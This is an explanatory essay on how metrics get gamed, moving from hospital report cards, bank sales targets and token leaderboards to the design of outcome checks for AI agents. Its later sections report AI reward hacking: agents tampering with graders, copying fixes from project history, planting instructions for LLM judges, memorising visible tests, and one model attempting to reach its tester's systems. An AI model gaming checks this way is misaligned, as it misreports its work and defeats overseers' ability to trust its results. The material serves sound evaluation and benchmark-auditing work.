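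Patient selection made the published results misleading. Among bypass patients, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point relative to other states, and earlier studies of New York, which followed only these patients, concluded that care had improved dramatically. Dranove and colleagues also followed all heart-attack patients, whether or not they had the operation. Those who had been in hospital in the previous year did worse after the report cards. They returned with heart failure about 2.3 percentage points more often, on a base of 9.4%, and had another heart attack about 0.5 points more often, on a base of 5.5%. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points if the report cards are assumed to have taken effect in 1993 in both states, but there was no significant rise if New York's took effect in 1991. Healthier patients had more bypass operations and got little benefit from them.

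These comparisons assume that nothing else made heart care in the two states diverge from care elsewhere, and they cover at most four years of the report cards. Dranove and colleagues think publishing results might do good in the longer run, if weak surgeons stop operating and others improve. They found one immediate benefit, which was that more of the severely ill heart-attack patients went to teaching hospitals. They advise judging hospitals on all patients with a given illness, not only those who have a given operation.

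The online shop could make the same mistake by scoring only the requests that its refund agent finishes. If the agent can hand difficult customers to a person, its score will rise as it hands over more of them. Scoring every request would prevent this, but the shop would then have to decide how much credit to give for a sensible handover.

### Activity that achieved nothing

Wells Fargo later had trouble with a measure of activity as well. In May 2024 it dismissed more than a dozen people in its wealth-management division after reviewing allegations that they had simulated typing to look busy. Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for 'Simulation of Keyboard Activity'* (2024) reported this from the bank's disclosures to the body that oversees US brokers. Gadgets that keep a computer mouse moving sell for under $20, according to InvestmentNews. The dismissals at one company don't show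 how common such faking is. Keyboard activity is an especially weak process metric because an employee can press keys all day without getting any closer to a result.

In 2026, employees at several technology companies inflated their AI use, a newer measure of activity. AI companies count usage in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Munis (2026) reported in *Fortune* that an employee at Meta built a leaderboard that tracked the token use of more than 85,000 colleagues and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". The staff used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user used 281 billion, about 400 times the average. According to The Decoder, some people left AI agents running for hours to raise their numbers. SemiAnalysis wrote that the leaderboard closed two days after the press reported on it.

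Amazon had a ranking too, and employees ran trivial tasks through the company's AI tool to climb it. Fortune (2026), relaying a *Financial Times* report in May, added that it wasn't clear whether a high rank brought anything more than "brownie points". In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely describes developers at Microsoft and Salesforce deliberately wasting tokens to meet usage targets. The companies soon scrapped the tracking, according to a July Fortune article (2026), and an Amazon senior vice-president asked staff not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI".

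Employers wanted staff to find new uses for AI, and counting tokens seemed an easy way to see who was trying. But agents use tokens on pointless tasks as well as useful ones. It is hard to say how much of the use was waste. Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months, though some of that spending may have been on useful work. It then limited each employee to $1,500 a month, with more available on request.

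Keyboard activity and token counts are crude measures, and a principal might hope to do better by measuring a step that matters. Doctors agree that patients with pneumonia need antibiotics. By the mid-2000s, the main body that accredits US hospitals and the federal agency that runs Medicare were judging hospitals on how many pneumonia patients got antibiotics within four hours. They relied on past records suggesting that slightly fewer patients died when treated that quickly, according to NEJM Clinician, and many hospitals set a goal of meeting the four-hour limit for 90% of patients.

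Kanwar, Brar and colleagues (2007), in *Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics*, compared patients at their hospital before and after the rule. MDedge, a medical news site, reported figures that Kanwar gave at a conference:

| | 2003, before the rule | 2005, after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics within four hours | 54% | 66% |
| Blood cultures taken before antibiotics | 47% | 70% |
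| Final diagnosis was pneumonia | about 76% | 59% |

The hospital got faster and took more of the blood samples that help doctors choose the right drug. But the share of these patients who turned out to have something other than pneumonia rose from about 24% before the rule to 41% afterwards, and average antibiotic use per patient went up. Kanwar and colleagues found no significant difference in deaths, though either the reduction the rule was meant to bring or an increase from the misdiagnoses could have been too small to show up in one hospital's records.

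The way the rule counted patients helps to explain this. It covered patients who left hospital with a diagnosis of pneumonia, even if the diagnosis had been uncertain when they arrived. A doctor who waited for more tests in a doubtful case might therefore fail the measure. If she gave antibiotics immediately and the patient turned out to have another illness, the patient was not counted. Because the metric penalised delay but not misdiagnosis, a hospital could protect its score by giving antibiotics immediately to anyone who might have pneumonia.

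A comparison of two years at a single hospital can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the kind of patient who came in. Still, the rule fits Mant and Hicks's warning about monitoring a process without good evidence that it improves results. Records that show slightly fewer deaths among patients treated early are much weaker evidence than the trials of heart-attack drugs, because patients with obvious pneumonia may be both quicker to diagnose and more likely to survive.

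### Letting doctors record an exception

The four-hour rule might have done less harm if doctors had been able to record that a diagnosis was uncertain. Some other quality measures allow this kind of exception. If a measure calls for a drug the patient can't take, the doctor records the medical reason and the case doesn't count as a failure. However, doctors might use such exceptions to excuse poor care.

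Stephen Persell, a doctor at Northwestern University, and his colleagues (2010) checked exceptions to quality measures that doctors had entered in electronic records. The doctors' reasons were appropriate 94% of the time, according to Cardiovascular Business' *AIM*. Measures that ignored the exceptions would have wrongly counted those cases as failures. Reviewing the exceptions also revealed some of the doctors' misconceptions, but Persell and his colleagues thought the reviewing would have to become more efficient before anyone could keep it up. According to Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified*, they also cautioned that the results might differ where money was at stake.

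Family doctors in England earned more if they met quality targets, and they could exclude unsuitable patients from the calculation. Tim Doran of the University of Manchester and colleagues (2008) analysed 8,105 practices, 96% of those in England. They found that practices rarely excluded patients to disguise missed targets, Contemporary Pediatrics reported.

The English doctors could exclude awkward patients from their results, much as the American surgeons had avoided such patients, but few of them abused this. One possible reason is that exclusions are recorded and can be audited, whereas statistics on operations don't show which patients a surgeon turned away. Excluding a patient also doesn't deprive him of treatment. A principal could similarly let AI agents depart from an expected step if they record the departure so it can be audited.

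### Answering for the method or for the result

A lot changes at once when an employer introduces a new metric, so psychologists have also studied the question in experiments. They distinguish between process accountability, where people expect to justify how they worked, and outcome accountability, where they expect to answer for the results. *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) examined two errors people make when conditions keep changing, which are sticking too closely to the rules and straying too far from them. In a task where people had to learn to make predictions from several imperfect cues, process accountability led to too much conformity and outcome accountability led to too much deviation.

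Suppose a rule for predicting sales works four times out of five. Someone who has to justify her method is safe following it, even when she has good reason to think today is an exception. Someone who answers only for results is tempted to override the rule whenever she has a hunch, and over many predictions she will do worse than the rule.

Outcome accountability had better results in a longer experiment, described in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017). The researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be accountable for their process, their outcomes, both or neither. Forecasters accountable for outcomes were more accurate than those accountable for process, and the gap grew over time, but the process group shared more useful knowledge with others. Those accountable for both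 were more accurate than the process group and shared knowledge better than the outcome group.

Outcome accountability did better here than earlier research on it would suggest, perhaps because the forecasters had ten months to learn from their mistakes. A forecasting tournament is also close to ideal for an outcome metric, because results arrive steadily and in large numbers, and forecasters can't cause the events or alter the record of them. The staff of a Wells Fargo branch could do the equivalent of both. The tournament is therefore evidence for measuring outcomes when workers can't tamper with them, but little evidence either way when they can.

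### What the cases share

In every case of gaming, people controlled at least part of the evidence used to judge them. Branch staff opened the accounts that counted as their sales, teachers had access to the answer sheets, and engineers decided how long to leave an agent running. Making the metric stricter didn't necessarily help, since Wells Fargo's employees met the extra conditions by faking more. In Chicago and in the heart-surgery study, the problem was exposed by a separate measurement that the people being judged had little power to influence. Chicago used a guarded retest, and the heart-surgery study used outcomes for everyone who had a heart attack.

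Searching for dishonest individuals would not have uncovered all of these problems. Surgeons who preferred healthier patients and doctors who gave antibiotics early may have broken no rule. Even where people did cheat, their managers were often partly responsible. *Bad Apples or Bad Orchards?*, a study of cheating on school tests, finds that large scandals tend to arise when school and district leaders push staff to cheat. At Wells Fargo, almost all the people who lost their jobs worked in the branches, but their superiors set the targets. A company that discards an AI agent for gaming a score and trains another on the same score should expect the new agent to game it too.

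It is much harder to learn from such cases how often metrics go wrong, because people write up failures but rarely write up metrics that work. The Chicago study comes closest to giving a rate, since Jacob and Levitt examined classrooms across the whole city, not only those under suspicion. They found no sign of altered answers in about 95% of them, although their method missed many milder cases and they didn't count subtler tricks, such as giving pupils extra time. Classrooms chosen at random for the retest kept 12.2 of their 14.5 points, so most of what the exam had recorded there was real.

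## Writing an outcome check that accepts every valid result

Chicago's schools could rely on their retest because teachers had no access to the answer sheets. After an AI agent has stopped, the person who assigned the work can check it in a similar way, with a program that reads a shop's database or tries out the finished software. But such a program accepts only the results its author allowed for, and agents often produce other valid ones.

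### Why grade the product and not the path

In its January 2026 guide, Anthropic advises engineers to resist the common temptation to test an agent by requiring particular tool calls in a particular order. It found such tests too brittle because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody anticipated. It concludes that grading what the agent produced is often better than grading the path it took.

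Even in the kettle refund, the agent can look up the customer, look up the order and read the policy in any of six sequences. Testing the database takes one rule instead of the many needed to test the path.

The word "often" allows exceptions. The final database doesn't show whether the agent checked who was asking, so Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent also requires a call to the identity check. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) look at steps for a different reason. Developers can't tell from a drop in an agent's overall score what went wrong, so they also test small pieces of behaviour, such as whether the agent runs a validator before declaring a job complete. But for complex tasks, Mullen and Gunderman too warn against enforcing a fixed sequence of calls.

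### From the wanted result to a check

The first step in writing an outcome check is to define the result. Anthropic's standard is that two experts, working separately, should reach the same verdict on whether a run passed. "Refund the customer" doesn't meet this standard because one expert might accept store credit and the other might not. The shop has to decide whether store credit counts, and anything the check requires should be clear from the agent's instructions. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a set of technical command-line tasks for agents. If the instructions for writing a script don't specify where to save it, but the tests only check one location, an agent can fail through no fault of its own.

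Next, the author finds where the environment records the result. For the refund, that is the shop's database, because a tool's confirmation may be wrong. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a clinical benchmark in which a tool reports a change that it never makes, and the grader relies on that report. The author can catch this fault by making the change once by hand and then checking the record.

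Then comes the check itself. Yao and colleagues compare the whole final database with a stored copy of the correct one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends the method because it leaves no room for subjective judgment. It also catches unwanted side effects, since any extra change makes the two databases differ. But a consistent verdict can be consistently wrong, and some τ-bench tasks have more than one correct final state. The alternative is to list conditions that every good result meets. For the kettle, these could be:

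- The order has exactly one new refund.
- The amount is $40.
- The money went to the customer's card or to her store credit.
- Nothing else in the database has changed since the run began, apart from timestamps and logs.

The third condition lets in the store credit that a stored copy would reject, and the fourth still catches side effects.

Written answers are harder to check than databases. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) recommends that a check comparing an answer with a stored text allow for equivalent wordings and redundant words. But a check can also be too tolerant. *Veritas* (2026), which audits the graders of several benchmarks, describes a grader for a task of finding genes whose activity differs between samples. The grader ignores wrongly listed genes, so an agent can list too many without lowering its score.

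### Trying the check on known answers

Before using the check, its author should run it on a reference solution, a result already known to be correct. If the reference solution passes, the task is possible and the check accepts at least one correct result. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) adds that the reference solution should pass reliably and well within the time and memory limits. Without that margin, correct work will sometimes fail because a machine was slow.

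One reference solution shows only that the check accepts one valid result. For the refund, the author could add a second reference solution that uses store credit, then try the check on some wrong results. *GameEngineBench* (2026), a test of agents that write code for a networked game engine, uses "mutants" as its wrong results, which are deliberately broken copies of its reference solutions. Mutants for the shop might be a refund of $400, two refunds of $40, a refund on the customer's previous order, and a closing message with no refund. If the check accepts any of them, it needs another condition.

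Many published checks would fail such a trial. The *Veritas* audit ran sample answers through the graders of 82 tasks in the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. For 27 of those tasks, the grader accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. The audit counted only faults it could demonstrate by running the grader, so the true number may be higher.

Checks can also break later. One task in CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, became impossible when a dataset disappeared from the web. Rerunning the reference solutions periodically would reveal such failures.

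### How many trials, and how to count them

An agent that passes a task once may fail it the next time, so each task needs several trials. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, runs each agent six times on every task (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

Two metrics summarise repeated trials. If an agent passes a task with probability p, and trials are independent, then

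pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

is the probability that at least one of k trials passes, and

pass^k = pᵏ

is the probability that all k pass. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a pass@3 of about 98%, but its pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%. With ten trials, pass@k is almost 100% and pass^k is about 6%.

Whether pass@k or pass^k matters more depends on the job. If an agent drafts ten versions of a program, one success is enough, as long as the company can reliably tell which version works when it chooses. An agent handling refunds gets one attempt per customer, and the shop wants every attempt to succeed, so pass^k is the better guide.

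Both numbers have to be calculated for each task and then averaged. Suppose an agent always passes half of its tasks and passes the other half 50% of the time. Its average success rate is 75%, and its average pass^3 is (1 + 0.125)/2, or about 56%. Cubing the average success rate would give 42%, which is too low. Real agents' success rates also vary across tasks. GPT-4o's average success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks was 61%, which would give a pass^8 of 2% if all the tasks were equally hard for it. Its measured pass^8 was about 25%. METR found that on tasks that take an expert about two hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, never passed another third, and sometimes passed the rest.

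Trials have to start from a clean environment to be independent. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the history of code changes left by earlier trials.

Errors in the check distort pass^k the most. If a check wrongly rejects 5% of good runs at random, a perfect agent has a pass^8 of only 66%. METR doesn't report which tasks agents complete with 99% reliability, partly because a few broken tasks could distort the result. Anthropic says that when a strong agent fails a task in all of 100 trials, the cause is more often a flaw in the task than in the agent.

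### Reading the failures

Someone has to read the traces of failed runs to decide whether the agent or the check was wrong. Anthropic doesn't take a score at face value until someone has done this. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench and later scored 95%.

Corrections to the grading produced only part of that rise. According to the benchmark team's account, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the score went from 42% to 78% when the researcher Nicholas Carlini replaced the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. The other 17 points came from regrading eight tasks by hand and removing the task with the missing dataset.

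Some of the grading faults came from a sensible allowance for variation between runs. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within the range those runs predicted. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range had no width, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. In one case, the expected answer was 96.124991… and the grader rejected 96.12. Other faults came from ambiguous instructions for which the grader accepted only one reading.

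Nobody had noticed the wrongly rejected answers while the best agents scored about 20%, because most failures were real. As agents improve, real failures become rarer and wrongly rejected answers make up a larger share of the recorded failures. The team found automatic grading good enough up to about 80%, but had to check the remaining tasks by hand.

A faulty check can also lead a company to choose an agent that ignores instructions. Anthropic reports that some METR tasks asked agents to reach a stated score, while the grader required them to exceed it. Claude followed the instruction and lost marks, while models that ignored the stated goal did better. When METR (2026) revised its set of 170 tasks in January, it removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the tasks were easy to cheat on.

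Claude Opus 4.5 failed the flight-booking task because it found a loophole that the check did not accept. Before anyone can repair the check, the airline has to decide whether to let its agent use the loophole. If the airline allows it, the check should accept the result. If not, the airline should close the loophole in its policy, because otherwise the agent loses marks for something the rules allow.

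*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found that 16 of 150 supposed failures by agents that operate a computer through its screen were good work that the grader had rejected. In eight of these, the agent had reached the goal by a valid route that the check on the computer's final state didn't recognise. A check on state can therefore still depend on the path, if the person who wrote it tests for traces that only one route leaves. The same audit found that AI judges detected only about half as many of these grading errors without the screenshots, which is a good reason to save the screenshots as well as the verdict.

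Reviewers who read only the failures can catch false rejections but not false acceptances, so each correction will raise the score. Reading a sample of passes as well guards against this bias.

### Faulty tests in two coding benchmarks

Software seems well suited to outcome checks because a program can run the tests. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the code and a description of a problem, and writes a patch (a change to the code). The patch passes if it satisfies hidden tests taken from the project's own fix and doesn't break what worked before. Software engineers screened the problems in 2024 to remove unfair ones, and the research group Epoch AI estimated that only 5–10% of those left were flawed.

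OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a higher figure. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. This figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI looked only at problems that a strong model often failed, but those 82 are already 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems.

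The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that required details of one particular solution. In a problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the problem description, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the agent hadn't been asked to do. For example, one patch to sympy, a mathematics library, originally fixed three issues. The agent sees a description of only one, but the tests cover all three.

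If no agent could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning shows it remembered the required parameter from the release notes for a later version of the software. A test that requires an unstated detail therefore favours a model that has seen the answer in training over one that only solves the problem.

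OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, while human engineers counted 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Some of the tests were too weak rather than too strict, so they passed incomplete work. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. By the lower count, 531 tasks are sound, so at least 56 of those passes were on broken tasks.

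Both benchmarks took their tests from real projects, where programmers had written them to confirm a particular change. A programmer who already knows the new function's name has no reason to write a test that also accepts other names. A company's existing tests may reject an agent's valid work for the same reason.

### What passing tests can miss

An agent can pass fair tests without cheating and still produce work that its principal wouldn't use. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 AI-written patches to three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. For comparison, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

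The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of those human patches, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. An agent would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its patches. Even after this adjustment, the agents' scores from maintainers averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, and about half of the patches that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge.

Maintainers rejected some patches for untidy code or for ignoring a project's conventions, which the tests were not meant to detect. They rejected others because the patch broke something else or failed to fix the problem, so some bad patches had passed the tests. The rejected human patches show that maintainers also disagree with each other or apply different standards over time. METR got similar results with a lower bar, which required a patch to be more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

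The agents may be capable of better work than they produced in the study. Each had one attempt and couldn't respond to a reviewer as a human programmer would, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. But a company that reads a test score as the share of patches it can use would overestimate that share.

The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected one for only 1 of 27 problems. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, which counted tests that could reject good work, on problems chosen because a strong model often failed them. METR counted good patches that tests had actually rejected, and many patches that fail a faulty test are bad anyway. The sample of 27 problems is also small enough that the true rate could be almost 20%.

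Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark for which more than 20 maintainers defined what they would accept in their own projects. Its graders combine tests with written criteria. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, reports 81% fewer false acceptances than on SWE-Bench Pro. The maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, and few companies could spend that long on everyday work. A quicker alternative is to have a person review a random sample of passing work and report the acceptance rate alongside the test score.

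### When the customer says nothing

A test suite at least reports pass or fail immediately. In customer support, the outcome is whether the customer's problem is solved, and often only the customer knows that. Many companies that sell support agents charge by result, so they have had to choose a proxy for it.

Intercom sells an agent called Fin for $0.99 per outcome, which usually means a resolution. A resolution is "confirmed" if the customer replies with something like "that helped". It is "assumed" if she leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help, and 24 hours of silence count as leaving. A customer who is annoyed by the answer and leaves therefore counts as a success, unless Fin detects her frustration and transfers her to a person. Intercom cancels the charge if she returns to the same conversation, and charges nothing if Fin's last message was a question she never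 answered.

Zendesk, a competitor, waits 72 hours and then uses a language model to assess from the conversation whether the request was satisfied. If the resolution passes, Zendesk labels it "verified" and charges for it. Otherwise, Zendesk labels it "contained" and doesn't charge. This is stricter than counting silence alone, but the model checks only the text. The conversation may look satisfactory even if the agent announced a refund that doesn't exist, as in the airline case that Advani found.

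The definition can also change while the agent stays the same. In May 2026, Zendesk began to include contained resolutions in the automated resolution rate it shows customers (Zendesk, 2026). If 500 of 1,000 conversations are verified resolutions, 200 are contained and 300 are neither, the rate is 50% under the old formula and 70% under the new one, although the help people received is the same. A principal who compares two periods or two sellers needs to recalculate both rates from the same categories.

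Customers who give up on one channel may return through another. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, a thread on Intercom's user forum, evidueMaker (2026) pointed out that Intercom can't connect a failed chat with an email three days later. Nobody in the thread had measured how often this happens. One participant, whose company has about 2,000 conversations a month, had found only a handful of wrongly counted resolutions and blamed most of them on customers not following good advice. That is one company's impression, and evidueMaker was considering selling an auditing tool, so neither account is strong evidence of how common the problem is.

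Another participant suggested that the company match customers across its channels by email address or phone number, flag anyone who makes contact again within 72 hours of a resolution, and repeat the search for seven days to see how much the number grows. Someone would then read a sample, since some of these customers will have a new problem. For refunds, the company can compare what the agent promised with the payment records, which works even if the customer never makes contact again.

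For questions and advice, silence is best recorded as unknown. Suppose that of 1,000 conversations, 400 end in thanks, 450 in silence and 150 in a handoff to a human colleague. The agent resolved between 40% and 85% of them, depending on how many of the silent customers had their problem solved. If the shop follows up with 100 randomly chosen silent customers and 20 still have their problem, its best estimate is 40% plus four-fifths of 45%, or 76%. Customers who don't answer the follow-up should stay in the unknown group. The shop should do the follow-up itself, because under Fin's terms the agent's seller earns $0.99 from each silent customer it counts as satisfied.

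## How agents pass outcome checks without doing the task

Many of the patches in METR's review passed their tests but were still unfit to merge, often because of honest mistakes. An agent can also pass by exploiting a flaw in the check, which is called reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, argues that what matters for a measurement is whether a solution violated the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no stated rule. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) don't count an unconventional method as a hack if it respects the evaluation's rules and demonstrates the ability being tested.

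### Three flaws that agents exploit

Suppose the online shop tests refund agents on old requests and compares the final database with a saved version of the correct one. If the agent can open the saved version, it can copy the answer. If it can edit the program that compares them, it can make any database pass. If the program only checks for a new row in the refunds table, an agent that can write to the table can add the row without sending any money. Most known hacks use one of these flaws: answers the agent can read, a grader it can alter, or tests that cover too little.

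Coding benchmarks often expose the answers because their tasks come from real projects, whose later history contains the fix. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' records of changes. Other models look answers up online. According to NIST, the testing company Scale AI found that models' scores fell by about 15% when it blocked a website that hosted many benchmarks.

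An agent can alter a grader that runs in the same environment as its work. The original SWE-bench set-up applied an agent's patch and then ran the tests in the same container, so a patch could include a file that changed the reported test results. Wang and colleagues sort the flaws they found into eight classes, most of which let the agent influence the grader. One class covers LLM judges, which an agent can sway by including instructions to the judge in its answer.

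Tests that cover too little are harder to spot, because nothing in the set-up is broken. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked AI models to write patches that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without fixing the problem. He then ran each passing patch alongside the project's own fix to compare their behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a passing patch that behaved differently from the real fix on 22.4% of the tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. The measured rate of loose tests therefore depends on which model writes the patches.

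Some of those differences may be legitimate variation. With the stronger attacker, only 21.8% of tasks had the two patches disagree on a case that the problem description mentions. The attacker also often submitted the real fix instead of an exploit. When Rajan didn't show it that fix, 31% of its supposed exploits matched the fix, and it often labelled those as the true fix.

Loose tests are most harmful in training, where they reward the wrong work. Rajan examined 873 runs from a coding model's training data, all of which had passed their tests. Two models reviewed the runs, and no person checked their verdicts. The first model judged 6.9% of the runs to be wrong fixes. Both models judged 6.4% wrong, and at least one judged 10.5% wrong.

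### Benchmarks that can be beaten

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, published an audit of eight well-known agent benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team's attacking agent scored about 100% on six of them, 98% on another and 73% on the last, without solving any of the tasks. A later paper by the team (Wang and colleagues) describes BenchJack, a program that directs coding agents to look for flaws in a benchmark and build an exploit. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and achieved nearly perfect scores on nine of them.

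BenchJack's exploits were limited to the information and actions available to a model during a normal test, so an ordinary agent could in principle use them too. But BenchJack was told to score highly without doing the work, and the models on public leaderboards were not. The audits therefore show that the benchmarks can be beaten without doing the work. Finding out whether a ranked model did this requires checking what it submitted.

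Rajan had models review some of those submissions, 1,344 passing patches from the leaderboard of DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. The models judged only 12 to be wrong, though his attackers could beat 9 of the benchmark's 112 tasks with a single attempt at each. Some of the 12 may be honest mistakes. The review can't rule out cheating of the IQuest kind, because a correct fix that an agent had copied from somewhere would not count as wrong.

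Leaderboard statistics can also give a false impression of cheating. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench, pass rates were 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Claude Sonnet 5.5 could exploit than on other tasks of equal difficulty. Rajan attributes most of this gap to tasks that are almost impossible to pass, whether honestly or by cheating, all of which fall into the unexploited group.

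### How often recent models try

Buntz recounts that in 2025, METR found reward hacking in deployed models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models tampered with graders, and on certain tasks where they could see the scoring program, they did so in every run. Those models are now obsolete, but their successors still hack rewards.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking skills by asking them to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated network, within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined in these tests sometimes tried to break the rules unprompted. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI examined five models and that the rate for one of them, GPT-5.4, was 14.1%. AISI used an AI monitor to find the attempts and treats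 its rates as minimums. It saw no clear trend between models' capability and how often they tried to cheat, and suspects that training methods matter more. In the most extreme case, a task was impossible because AISI had misconfigured it, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

Frequent cheating can also make a model impossible to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) saw GPT-5.6 Sol extract hidden source code that described the expected answer, and use trial submissions to learn about hidden tests. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats such runs:

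| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Discard them | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

The middle figure comes from R&D World, which also quotes METR as saying it considers none of the three a robust measurement. Counting every cheat as a failure is strict, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, under that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same as the older Claude Opus 4.6. Discarding the runs with cheating isn't neutral either, because it removes many of the longest tasks, which are the most informative.

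Agents may look for answers even when there are none to find. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 hard tasks from large software projects, after removing all later history and cutting off the network. Nearly every model still searched for the fix, first in the project's history and then across the whole disk. These searches were most common on the hardest tasks and often began after honest work had stalled. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui flagged on only one task, for behaviour Gui thought was ordinary engineering.

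Gui's most serious category includes listing system folders, which an honest programmer might also do, so his evidence that models search for answers is stronger than his evidence of how often they do it. He thinks the models learned to search in training environments that leaked answers. That would explain why they search a sealed environment, but he didn't test it. He also couldn't run OpenAI's models in his set-up.

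### Visible and held-out tests

An agent that games loose tests leaves less evidence than one that searches for answers, because it only writes code. One way to measure this gaming is to hold out some tests that the agent never sees. The agent can run the visible tests as often as it likes while it works. The measure is the gap v − h, where v is the share of visible tests its program passes and h is the share of held-out tests it passes.

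*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has 30 tasks built around this measure. In each, an agent has to write a whole program from a written specification. The programs range from a reader for a common data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to the core of an operating system, at about 110,000. On average, a task has 59 visible tests and 93 held-out ones. For a database, a visible test might check that the program can join two tables or group rows, while a held-out test checks that it can do both in one query. The held-out tests add no requirements to the specification, and a reference program passes all of them, so an agent that does the job properly should have a gap near zero.

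All kinds of agents passed almost all the visible tests, but their results on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks with reference programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in the reference program's size, although size predicted it only loosely.

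Weaker models had larger gaps, and even the strongest had some. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a difference between smaller and larger models, but they ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. The finding is therefore about ability, which is only partly related to size. If a company switched to a cheaper model, the visible test results would look the same, but the software would be worse.

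Selecting an agent's work by test score can favour work that passes the tests without doing the task. In one run, OpenAI's agent Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. A search program repeatedly asked Codex for new versions and favoured those that scored highest on the visible tests. An early version was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program chose a later version, which was a table of memorised answers to the visible tests and passed 97% of them but none of the held-out ones.

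Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote each feature separately and the features didn't work together. For that reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. That is a broad use of the term, because an honest but limited programmer would also do worse on harder tests. The real compiler, for example, had a gap of 10 points. A small gap doesn't mean the software works, since a program that passes no tests has a gap of zero. A principal who wants to know whether the software works should look at the held-out score, h, and use the gap to judge how much the visible score overstates performance.

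Careful developers can also leave gaps in their tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler under human supervision. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected but accepted. Its developers had tested it on more than 900 programs, but none checked whether it rejected invalid code.

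The same team's earlier experiments suggest that the problem grows with optimisation. Agents tried to speed up small pieces of code for graphics chips, and the team then tested each piece inside a full AI training job. After 10 rounds of improvement, 26.4% of tasks had a piece that ran faster alone but did not speed up the full job. The share rose to 57.8% after 100 rounds.

### Loopholes that record their own use

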